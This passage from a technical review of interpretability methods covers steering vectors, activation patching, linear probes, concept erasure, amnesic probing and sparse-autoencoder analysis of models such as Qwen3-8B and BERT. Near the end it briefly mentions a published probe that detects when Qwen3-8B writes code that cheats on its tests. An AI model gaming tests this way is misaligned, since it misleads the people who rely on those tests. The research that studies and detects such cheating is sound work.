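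The output also has to stay coherent. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B when it faced conflicting instructions, such as a request for JSON and another for plain text. In one setting, an automatic checker gave the replies a score of 0.276, but 98.3 percent of them were repetition loops. To account for this problem, Sadeghi and Becker measure each push's side effect on neutral sentences as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the push. They then compare directions whose side effects are equal, though they note that such directions can still disrupt the task by different amounts.

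### One verb and layer 24

Gong and colleagues ran the most complete set of these tests on a tool-use decision. They used their pairs of coding requests, in which Qwen3-8B calls a tool for verbs like "write" but not for verbs like "discuss". They built a steering vector from 300 pairs and tested it on 200.

Patching had already pointed to the state at layer 24 of 36 and the last prompt position. The researchers averaged the differences between the paired states there to get a single vector, then added it to or subtracted it from only that state.

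| Change at layer 24 | Calls before | Calls after | Score before | Score after | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to "discuss" requests | 0% | 100% | 25.11 | 32.50 | 1.03 (sufficiency) |
| Subtract from "write" requests | 100% | 0% | 32.28 | 24.80 | 1.04 (necessity) |

They repeated this at neighbouring layers on a separate set of pairs, with a new vector for each layer. Adding the vector produced calls in 82 percent of cases at layer 22 and in all cases at layers 23 to 25. Subtracting it left 45.7 percent of calls at layer 22, 12 percent at layer 23 and none at layers 24 and 25. Layer 24 is the first of the four where both changes work completely, but the effect builds up over several layers. Random vectors had almost no effect at layers 22, 23 and 25, but adding one at layer 24 produced calls in 18.7 percent of cases, which is another reason to draw several random vectors.

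A linear probe at the same position separated the two kinds of request with an AUROC above 0.9 at layer 1. The gap between them along the layer-24 vector stayed near zero for the first fifteen layers and rose sharply only in layers 20 to 23. A researcher relying on the probe alone would have placed the decision more than twenty layers too early, because the probe could succeed by detecting the kind of verb in the request.

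The vector might also represent the kind of verb, or something specific to coding. To test this, the team applied the vector to web searches, database queries and emails, with new tools and new verbs such as "retrieve" and "dispatch". They kept its direction but rescaled its length using separate examples from each new domain. The vector switched every decision both ways, while random vectors of the same length switched none.

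A harder test used τ²-Bench, in which a model handles long customer-service conversations. The telecom conversations contained 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector at its original length suppressed 36.7 percent of Qwen3-8B's calls, and adding it induced calls at 70.0 percent of the points where the model would have replied in text. The random vector changed 1.5 and 0 percent, respectively. So the direction matters outside the coding prompts, but nearly two thirds of the calls remained after subtraction. Calls evidently don't all depend on the vector to the same extent, despite the necessity of 1.04 on the matched pairs.

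Finally, the team tested requests with no instruction to act, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". Subtracting the vector suppressed 93.1 percent of the calls that these requests normally triggered, so the vector probably doesn't represent only the verb. Subtracting it at one and a half times its length suppressed all of the calls, compared with 16.2 percent for a random vector.

They built separate vectors for six other models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families. Across all seven models, sufficiency ranged from 0.81 to 1.03 and necessity from 0.61 to 1.04. Transfer to conversations varied much more. The vectors turned 7.5 percent of text replies into calls in Qwen3.5-4B and 92 percent in Mistral. In Qwen3.5-9B, a random vector at 1.5 times the usual length suppressed 73.8 percent of calls on the requests without instructions, so complete suppression by the real vector is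 weaker evidence there.

All these tests score only the first token of the reply. Gong and colleagues didn't evaluate whether the induced calls chose a suitable tool or gave it sensible inputs.

### Is calling the tool the default?

Gong and colleagues argue that the prompt already makes a call likely and that "discuss" suppresses it, although the more obvious interpretation of the vector is that "write" adds a signal in favour of a call.

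Qwen3-8B's average probability of making a tool call was 0.85 with neutral verbs such as "consider" and "handle", and 0.004 with verbs like "discuss". Most of the tendency to call a tool came from the part of the prompt that explains how to format a call. The probability was close to 1 for both kinds of request with that part alone, and close to zero without it.

The team then examined how the vector forms in layers 20 to 23, where MLPs contribute 77.7 percent of it and attention contributes the rest. They used transcoders, which approximate an MLP's update as a sum of features, each adding a fixed direction when active. Features that were more active for "discuss" requests contributed about twice as much to the gap as those more active for "write" requests, mostly by opposing the vector. When the researchers switched off the five strongest of these suppressing features, calls on "discuss"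 requests rose from 3.0 to 25.5 percent. Switching off randomly chosen suppressing features from the same layers had no such effect.

Another experiment supports the same reading. The team replaced the MLP updates of layers 20 to 23 in "write" requests with those from the paired "discuss" requests. This moved the states about three quarters of the way along the vector towards the "discuss" side, yet the model still made a call 93 percent of the time. The opposite swap moved "discuss" states about three quarters of the way to the "write" side, and the call rate rose to 95 percent. The model therefore tends to call the tool unless the state is near the "discuss" end, as we would expect if calling were the default. Restoring only the original position along the vector brought the call rate back up to 100 percent for "write" requests and down to 0 for "discuss" requests.

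The "default" depends on which prompts count as neutral, though. "Handle" and "process" are themselves instructions to do something. When the prompt contained only the coding task, without a verb, the model called the tool 32.3 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for neutral verbs and 100 percent for verbs like "write". Relative to the task alone, then, "write" does raise the call rate. A verb's effect also depends on the tool. "Review" led to a call in 4 percent of requests when the tool wrote files, and in all of them when the tool submitted reviews. The evidence for active suppression is good, but it applies to a particular prompt format in which a call was already likely.

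### Moving wrong answers to the right centroid

Rana tested whether the centroids of 62 factual answers could be used to correct a model's mistakes. For each question a model answered wrongly, Rana took the vector from the wrong answer's centroid to the right answer's centroid and added it once to the hidden state at the last prompt position. Rana computed these vectors from raw hidden states, not whitened ones, and ran the test separately at seven depths, from 20 to 90 percent of the way through the network, on 121 to 233 wrong answers per model.

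Rana's changes to the hidden state corrected at most 1 percent of mistakes when made before the layer where answers become readable. After that layer, changes made at later layers worked more often.

| Model | Mistakes corrected at 90% depth |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83% |

Moving the hidden state the same distance in a random direction changed the reply in 14 to 34 percent of cases but produced the right answer in only 2 to 4 percent. Moving it towards a randomly chosen third answer produced that answer in 82 to 95 percent of cases, so the method doesn't rely on a hidden bias in the model towards the right answer. The same method turned right answers into wrong ones in 68 to 89 percent of cases.

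Early moves might fail because they are smaller. Centroids lie further apart in later layers, so a move is 3 to 5 percent of the state's length at 20 percent depth and 42 to 49 percent at 90 percent depth. Rana therefore compared moves of similar size on either side of the onset. At the last tested depth before the onset, a full move was 5 to 8 percent of the state's length and corrected at most 1 percent of mistakes. At the first tested depth at or after the onset, half a move was 6 to 8 percent of the state's length and corrected 4 to 16 percent of mistakes.

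For Llama-3.2-1B, Rana also tried larger moves at the layers before the onset layer. A move of 17 percent of the hidden state's length corrected 36 percent of mistakes at the onset layer and at most 2 percent at earlier layers. At 44 percent of the length, the early moves corrected no more mistakes than random moves did (4 percent). They changed up to 28 percent of replies, but almost never to the right answer.

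One layer before the onset, the hidden state contains a readable difference that the model doesn't use at that layer. The nearest centroid already matched the model's answer in 28 to 35 percent of cases, far above chance, but moving the state between centroids was no better at changing the answer than moving it at random. Rana suggests that attention brings the answer to the last position only at the onset and overwrites anything added earlier, but hasn't tested this.

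The success of late moves is harder to interpret because, at 90 percent depth, a move nearly half as long as the state itself may directly cause the model to output the answer's name, regardless of how the model normally uses centroids. Rana acknowledges this and relies more on the onset and the failure of random moves. The random moves don't do much to rule out this explanation, because a random vector wouldn't favor any answer's name. The third-answer moves don't rule it out either, since they could directly produce the third answer's name. The size-matched comparison is the best evidence, although its effects are much smaller than the headline figures. Removing the output vectors of the answer words from the moves, as Rana did for the readout, would be a useful further test.

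### Probe weights or a difference in means?

A probe's weights and the difference in means are often both available, and they can have very different effects when added to a state. Marks and Tegmark made an early comparison in 2023. They tried to make LLaMA-2 models label false statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true, and the reverse, using directions from other kinds of statement. They measured the result as

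effect = (D_changed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does genuine ones. The formula for the opposite change is analogous.

| Source of the direction | Model | False to true: weights | False to true: means | True to false: weights | True to false: means |
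|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 13B | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Statements about cities | 70B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 13B | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 70B | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

Across four sets of true and false statements, changing the hidden state along the difference in means had a larger effect than changing it along the logistic regression weights in 14 of 16 comparisons. The difference was large in the 13B model and mostly small in the 70B model. The two kinds of probe nevertheless classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

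The earlier two-dimensional example suggests why. The centroids were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but the best weights were (10.5, −9.5) because the second component helps cancel noise in the first. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it would move the probe's output from one group's average to the other's. In the example, the scaled weights are about (1.1, −1.0). Adding them moves the first component only 55 percent of the way between the groups and also shifts the second, which has the same average in both groups. The probe's output would change fully, but a later layer that used only the first component would receive about half of the change. In general, the fraction of the distance covered between the centroids is the squared cosine between the weights and the difference in means, so at a cosine of 0.2 it would be 4 percent.

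With this scaling, the push along the weights is also shorter, about 1.5 units in the example compared with 2 for the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker make a fairer comparison by holding the side effect on neutral text constant. They varied the correction strength λ, described earlier, to test directions ranging from covariance-corrected weights to the difference in means. The best probes had λ near the average variance per component. The best steering directions had λ between 10 and 316 times that, which puts them much closer to the difference in means. In a sweep over layers, the best steering direction had a larger λ than the best probe in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

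How much the choice of direction matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21 to 64 percent of the effect of the difference in means. For positive and negative sentiment, the two directions had about the same effect, and a direction between them worked 27 to 56 percent better than the difference in means. Most of this gain disappeared when the researchers built and tested the directions on the same kind of text.

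*How Language Models Choose Sides* reports that, at layer 12, the "IID mass-mean" direction separated the outcomes best but reached a steering score of only 0.156, while the average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict between instructions, reached 0.530. In Marks and Tegmark's terminology, an IID mass-mean probe includes the correction for covariance. If the term means the same here, the result fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the direction that separates best is a poor one to add, rather than being a counterexample. The success of the averaged probes suggests that combining several situations can cancel what is specific to each.

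Strong steering doesn't show that a direction represents what its label suggests, either. The last two rows of the table come from text that was likely or unlikely, but neither true nor false. In the 13B model, the difference in means from this text had an effect of 0.70, close to the 0.77 from statements about cities. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so either property could have produced the change. A difference in means includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, which may be part of why it steers well.

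When none of the tested directions changes the output, the researcher may have constructed them badly, or there may be no vector that would change it when added at that layer. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tries to distinguish these cases by including a vector optimised directly for its effect on the output. This is a sensible check when other directions fail, but success with the optimised vector is harder to interpret, because optimisation can find vectors that change the output through computations the model doesn't normally use.

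### A flip through a silent unit

Even a plain difference in means can change the output by an abnormal route. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, construct a small circuit that shows how. It takes a hidden state with four components and computes three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

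u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The circuit adds the units and chooses outcome A if the sum is positive, and B otherwise. Each outcome has two natural hidden states, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Hidden state | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
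| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the difference flips both B states to A. The first flips only because of u₃, which is 0 for every natural state, so a researcher would wrongly believe that they had reproduced the way the circuit normally produces A. The second flips through u₁, which also produces A naturally. Grant and colleagues describe the flip in general as depending on the hidden route through u₃, but that is true only of the first B state.

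They also show that the flip disappears when they restrict the changed states to mixtures of the natural A states, and take this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused it. However, averages can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. The average of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), makes all three units 0, so the circuit classifies A's own centroid as B. Replacing a state with this centroid would fail to produce A, even though the layer fully determines the outcome.

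An abnormal state can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, the first altered B state still produces A when a separate context value is below 0.75, but it produces a third outcome, C, when that value is above 0.75. Natural states produce C only when the value exceeds 1.25. An intervention that seems to have no side effects on one set of prompts may therefore behave differently on another.

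In tests on real models, Grant and colleagues found that several common interventions, including mean-difference patching, produced hidden states further from natural states than natural states are from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate a result. The unnatural part of a state doesn't affect the output if the next computation doesn't use it, or uses only the sign of a component whose sign hasn't changed.

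One check is whether later parts of the model respond normally. Gong and colleagues measured how strongly three late attention heads supported the tool-call marker. In "write" requests, their average contributions were 6.99, 5.60 and 24.58. In "discuss" requests they were much lower, but adding the vector raised them to 6.91, 5.30 and 24.43. Replacing the whole layer-24 state with one from a real "write" request also produced a call every time. Neither result rules out every hidden route, but both make it less likely that the vector works mainly through one.

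### The subspace illusion

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction of a hidden state instead of the whole state. For a direction v of length 1, they replace the state's component along v with the component from another run:

h' = h + (v·h_source − v·h) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that changing a subspace of the hidden state can change the output as if the model used a feature, even when that feature is disconnected from the output.

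A state with two components is enough to see how. Suppose the first component is +1 when the model is going to call a tool and −1 when it isn't, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but later layers would open a tool call if it ever became positive. The model makes its actual decision somewhere else. Now we patch along v = (1, 1)/√2, from a tool-calling state (1, 0) into a direct-answer state (−1, 0). The components along v differ by √2, so the patched state is

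(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second component is now positive, and the model calls the tool. The two runs differ in the readable component, but the patch changed the model's behavior through the dormant one. Patching either component alone doesn't change the behavior, and neither does patching the whole state, which gives (1, 0). A strong effect from patching a single direction is reason to suspect this illusion if patching the whole state has no effect.

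Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to how Makelov and colleagues define an illusion, but don't dispute that such cases can occur. They argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition, so a test based on it could reject good explanations. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two sides disagree only in part. Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching directions, but ask for additional evidence that a direction is faithful to the model's normal computation, and Wu and colleagues credit their examples with advancing the field.

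The risk of this illusion depends largely on how a direction is constructed. In the two-component example, the difference in means is (2, 0), with nothing along the dormant component because that component is 0 for both outcomes. Adding this difference to the hidden state has no effect on the output, which is the correct result. A penalised linear probe would also give the dormant component no weight. The illusion is mainly a danger for directions that researchers find by searching for an effect on the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method at the centre of this dispute, searches in this way. It trains a change of coordinates until swapping some of the new coordinates between runs produces the intended behaviour.

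Grant and colleagues tried to make such searches safer by also penalising altered states that differ from natural states with the same intended values. In a synthetic task, training on this penalty alone rather than on behaviour reduced the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and both methods had success rates above 99 percent. The directions found with the penalty also worked better on classes outside the training data. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance reduces the risk of hidden routes but doesn't eliminate it.

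## Cases where readable and used information differ

Two tiny networks give clear examples, one of information that is readable but not used and the other of information that is used but not readable. They help in interpreting experiments on real models, where the difference is rarely as clear.

### Two tiny networks

In the first network, the hidden state has two components. The first, h₁, is +1 if a request asks for a calculation and −1 otherwise. The second, h₂, is +1 if the request is in French and −1 otherwise. The network calls a calculator if 1·h₁ + 0·h₂ is positive. A linear probe can identify the French requests perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ can't affect the output because its weight is 0.

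This is harder to notice if the calculation requests in the data are exactly the French ones, because h₂ then also predicts the tool call perfectly. A penalised probe for tool calls would give h₁ and h₂ equal weights. Flipping the sign of either one would move the probe's prediction to 0.5, but only flipping h₁ changes what the network does.

In real transformers also, the last layer's hidden states at earlier positions have no effect on the next token, however well a probe can read them.

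In the second network, h₁ and h₂ are each +1 or −1, independently of each other, and the network calls the tool when they match. It computes

y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) + ReLU(−h₁ − h₂) − 1

which is 1 when the signs match and −1 when they don't. Flipping either component always reverses the decision. But calls occur at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and direct answers at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so both centroids are (0, 0). With equal numbers of each state, logistic regression ends up with weights of zero and predicts 0.5 for every request.

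In general, if all outcomes have the same centroid, no linear predictor can beat a constant one on cross-entropy or any other convex loss. *LEACE* (2023) proves this and the converse, that a linear predictor can do better if the centroids differ. The result applies to convex losses, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC can still be informative when the centroids are equal. Suppose a score is always 0 for calls, but is −1 for three quarters of direct answers and 3 for the rest. Both averages are 0, but a random call scores higher than a random direct answer 75 percent of the time. In the second network, AUROC is 0.5 in every direction.

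### Erasing a label

Erasure removes the directions that carry a label from a hidden state and leaves the rest.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear probe with weights w and subtract each state's component along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Removing the probe's direction w from each state leaves a changed state h′ for which w·h′ is 0, so the probe can no longer tell the states apart. A new probe may still succeed along another direction, so the researchers train one on the changed states, remove its direction as well, and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label.

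In the earlier two-dimensional example, with centroids at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a correlation of 0.9, the best probe was right 99 percent of the time. After projecting out that probe's direction, a second probe is still right about 69 percent of the time, because the first probe's weights don't point along the difference between the centroids. A second projection removes the remaining information about the label, but it also removes all other information because the example has only two dimensions.

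Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors that carried gender associations. A linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100 percent accuracy before erasure and 49.3 percent after 35 rounds. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 percent after erasure.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs no repetition. It whitens the states, finds the directions there that correlate with the label, and transforms the part of each state along those directions back to the original coordinates. It then subtracts that part. For two outcomes, the formula reduces to

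h′ = h − s(h)·(c_A − c_B), where s(h) = (c_A − c_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) / (c_A − c_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (c_A − c_B)

Here μ is the average of all the states and Σ is their overall covariance. The method estimates the label with covariance-corrected weights but subtracts along the difference in means. This makes the two centroids equal, so by the theorem no linear predictor can do better than a constant one.

In the two-dimensional example, s(h) is proportional to h₁ − 0.9h₂, and the erased state is (0.9h₂, h₂). The method replaces the first component with the value predicted from the second. For example, (0.5, 1.5) becomes (1.35, 1.5). The average squared change is 1.19, compared with 2 for setting the first component to zero and 3 for the two rounds of INLP. *LEACE* proves that no linear map plus a constant can equalise the centroids with a smaller change.

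Setting the component along the difference in means to zero is a reasonable way to remove information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection removed gender from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test whether a model relies on a property. If it does, its performance should fall when the property is erased. They used INLP to erase six properties from the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment the word itself was visible in the input, so accuracy before erasure was about 94 percent.

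| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
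| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries in BERT are the clearest case of readable information that the model doesn't use at the layer probed. A probe found them far more often than guessing would, yet erasing them did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers.

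The other rows need to be compared with the random directions. Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it nearly as much. BERT's hidden states have only 768 components, so little was left either way. For coarse part of speech, erasure lowered accuracy by 32 points and random removal by about 4, so most of that drop comes from the particular directions INLP removed.

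Those directions could also carry other properties that correlate with the label. To check, the team gave the erased labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech, but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed more than the relations themselves.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero (0.085, with a p-value of 0.871). Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't track how much a property matters to the task. Six properties are too few to establish this, because the result is compatible with even a strong correlation in either direction. The comparison also doesn't account for how easy each property is to guess. The probe for the type of name has the highest accuracy, but it beats always guessing the most common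 label by only 7 points. Ranking the properties by this margin instead gives a correlation of 0.77 with the drop in word accuracy. The phrase-boundary results still show that a readable property can be unimportant, but the table doesn't show that readability and importance are unrelated.

The average drop can also hide large differences between examples. When BERT couldn't see the word it was predicting, erasing coarse part of speech cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3 to 16.6 percent, but on nouns only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent. A decision could similarly matter for some requests and hardly at all for others.

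The choice of eraser can change where a property seems to matter. *LEACE* repeated the experiment for 18 parts of speech, erasing them from one layer of BERT at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common label. Word prediction suffered most at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, which barely changed it before layer 8. Much of the damage at layer 6 probably came from the hundreds of extra dimensions INLP removed.

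### Did the intervention remove the property and nothing else?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, directly measured how reliably interventions target one property and leave another alone. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", in which BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The interventions targeted whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and were meant to leave alone the number of the nearby noun, "keys".

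They trained separate validation probes on other data and applied them to the changed states. For an intervention that should turn singular into plural,

completeness = 1 − TV(probe's output, certain plural)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. After erasure, the output should be 50/50 instead, and they rescale the distance so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. A second score measures how little the probe for the other noun changed. They call it selectivity, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, so we call it preservation. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either one is low.

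The table gives results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Moves the state to the other value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Same, guided by a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

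INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, but INLP removes the classifiers' directions from the state, while AlterRep pushes the state to the opposite side of their decision boundaries. With AlterRep, BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb fell from 98.6 percent to nearly zero in most settings. But in layers 1 to 9, FGSM and two other nonlinear methods were more reliable than AlterRep.

The low completeness of erasure may partly reflect how Canby and colleagues measure it. Suppose a validation probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 for every erased state, whatever the original subject. Its output then contains no information about the subject, but the completeness score is only 0.2. This could easily happen, since the probe was not trained on erased states. Canby and colleagues raise a similar concern, noting that an English noun is either singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds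 to a state in which number is missing. A researcher who erases a decision should therefore also train a new probe on the erased states and check whether it predicts the original decision better than chance.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. It reports perfect completeness, again measured with probes, for a new intervention called HDMI.

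### Counting objects in images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between readable and used information in a single network. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, which it did with 100 percent accuracy. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from this token.

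For the patching tests, the researchers made pairs of images, such as one with a square and a rectangle and another with only the square. They copied hidden states between the two runs, one layer at a time. They also trained probes on the same kinds of token to predict the total count.

| Token | Depth | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape present in both images | Middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
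| Shape present in both images | Final layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final layers | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

In the first row, the square is in both images, so copying its state from one run to the other adds no shape. Yet in the middle layers, the copy changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. The square's state must therefore contain information about the rest of the image.

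The patching result doesn't show that the rectangle's state holds a complete count. Copying that state from an image with three shapes into the run on an image with only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The probe had to identify the exact count from ten options, whereas patching only had to move the answer up or down. A state that distinguished only "alone" from "not alone" could therefore pass the patching test and do badly on the probe. The probes were also all linear and trained on only about 750 images, so the count might have been readable with more data or a nonlinear probe.

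The second row makes sense, at least for the last layer, because the network reads its answer from CLS. The shapes' states after that layer are therefore like h₂ in the first tiny network. For the third row, Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing to CLS in the middle layers. Anything patched in there may be outweighed by what arrives later from the shapes, which still hold information from the original image. They call this explanation preliminary, and they checked the patterns on 20 pairs of images with one trained network.

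### Which parts of a probe's direction does the model use?

A direction can affect behaviour even if the model doesn't use everything a probe reads along it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told the model to respond to factual statements with the wrong answer, "True" or "False", and used a probe to predict whether each statement was actually true. The probe read the layer 20 hidden state at the last prompt token and had an AUROC of 0.98.

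They broke the hidden state into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is how active that feature is in the current state, which is zero for most features. Their SAE had 16,384 features. Multiplying both sides by the probe's weights gives

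w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

so w·dᵢ measures how strongly feature i would move the probe if it were active. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of this number. They then made a second ranking by how sensitively the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to a small change in each fᵢ.

The two rankings had only 22 of their top 200 features in common, compared with 2.4 expected by chance. The researchers removed groups of features by subtracting their contributions fᵢdᵢ from the hidden state and counted how often the answer changed.

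| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% with 16 features, 27% with 54 |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared features. A large change in a probe's prediction is therefore weak evidence that an intervention will change the model's behaviour.

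The team selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. That may explain some of their effect, but not all of it, because the 16 features at the top of the sensitivity ranking alone changed only 5.4 percent of answers. The gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller in the robustness checks. When the team ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2 percent of answers and the probe-only ones changed 8.5 percent.

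Erasing the probe's full direction changed 18.1 percent of answers, so the study does not show that the direction is unused. The problem is that ranking features by w·dᵢ does not account for how active they are. A selection that did account for activity changed 17.6 percent of answers with only 16 features.

Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from "True" to "False" and 4 went the other way. The model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so there were many more "True" answers that could change. Even so, about 12 percent of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4 percent of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent, so removing these features made the model say "False" more often but didn't make it more honest.

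These results come from one probe, model, layer and SAE. The effect varied by topic, from 24 percent of answers about Spanish translations to none about two other kinds of statement. It also varied with the number of features, peaking at 31 percent with 96 shared features and falling to 10 percent with 126, because some of the added features had the opposite effect.

In a second test, Tiwari and colleagues used an SAE to study a published probe that detects when Qwen3-8B writes code that cheats on its tests. The SAE's reconstruction of the hidden states preserved only 26 percent of the probe's signal. Removing SAE features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed states, but almost none on the original ones. Before using an SAE to explain a probe, a researcher has to check that the reconstruction preserves the information the probe uses.

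### What a probe recovers and what a model reports

Researchers can also look for unused information by asking the model for it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the hidden states of one of them, without changing the text. They asked the model which sentence had been altered and compared its answer with that of a linear probe applied at the position just before the model's reply. Guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time.

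The developers of OLMo publish copies saved during training, so the team could follow both scores over time.

| Model and layer of the change | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens, layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model, layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, a probe could read the location almost perfectly at the same position where the model failed to report it. But the comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples in each round of testing, while the model had to answer without any. A model so early in training may not understand the question. The gap at layer 6 of the released model is harder to explain this way, because the same model could answer well when the change was made at layer 0.

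The added vectors in these three tests were four times as long as a typical hidden state, so they could easily leave a readable trace. Even before training, the probe found the right sentence 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent with shuffled labels. In separate networks with random weights and even larger changes, a probe could still find the location 21.5 percent of the time after 256 more tokens of unrelated text.

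Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can locate such a change without any general ability to inspect its own computation. Their results don't show that the model uses the features the probe reads, even when its answer is correct. The probe's labels were also the true locations rather than the model's answers, so a high score on the early model doesn't show whether its wrong answers were readable in advance.

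### When an intervention changes nothing

A null result can also mislead when a network stores redundant copies of its decision. Suppose it stores three copies, h₁, h₂ and h₃, each +1 for a tool call and −1 for a direct answer, and calls the tool if their sum is positive. When all three are +1, flipping any one leaves a sum of 1, so the network still calls the tool. Flipping any two reverses the decision. A researcher who tested the copies one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses none of them.

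Erasing the label from the whole hidden state would remove all three copies, but a transformer can also hold copies at other positions. If a researcher erases a decision from the last position at layer 20, attention at layer 21 may copy it back from an earlier token.

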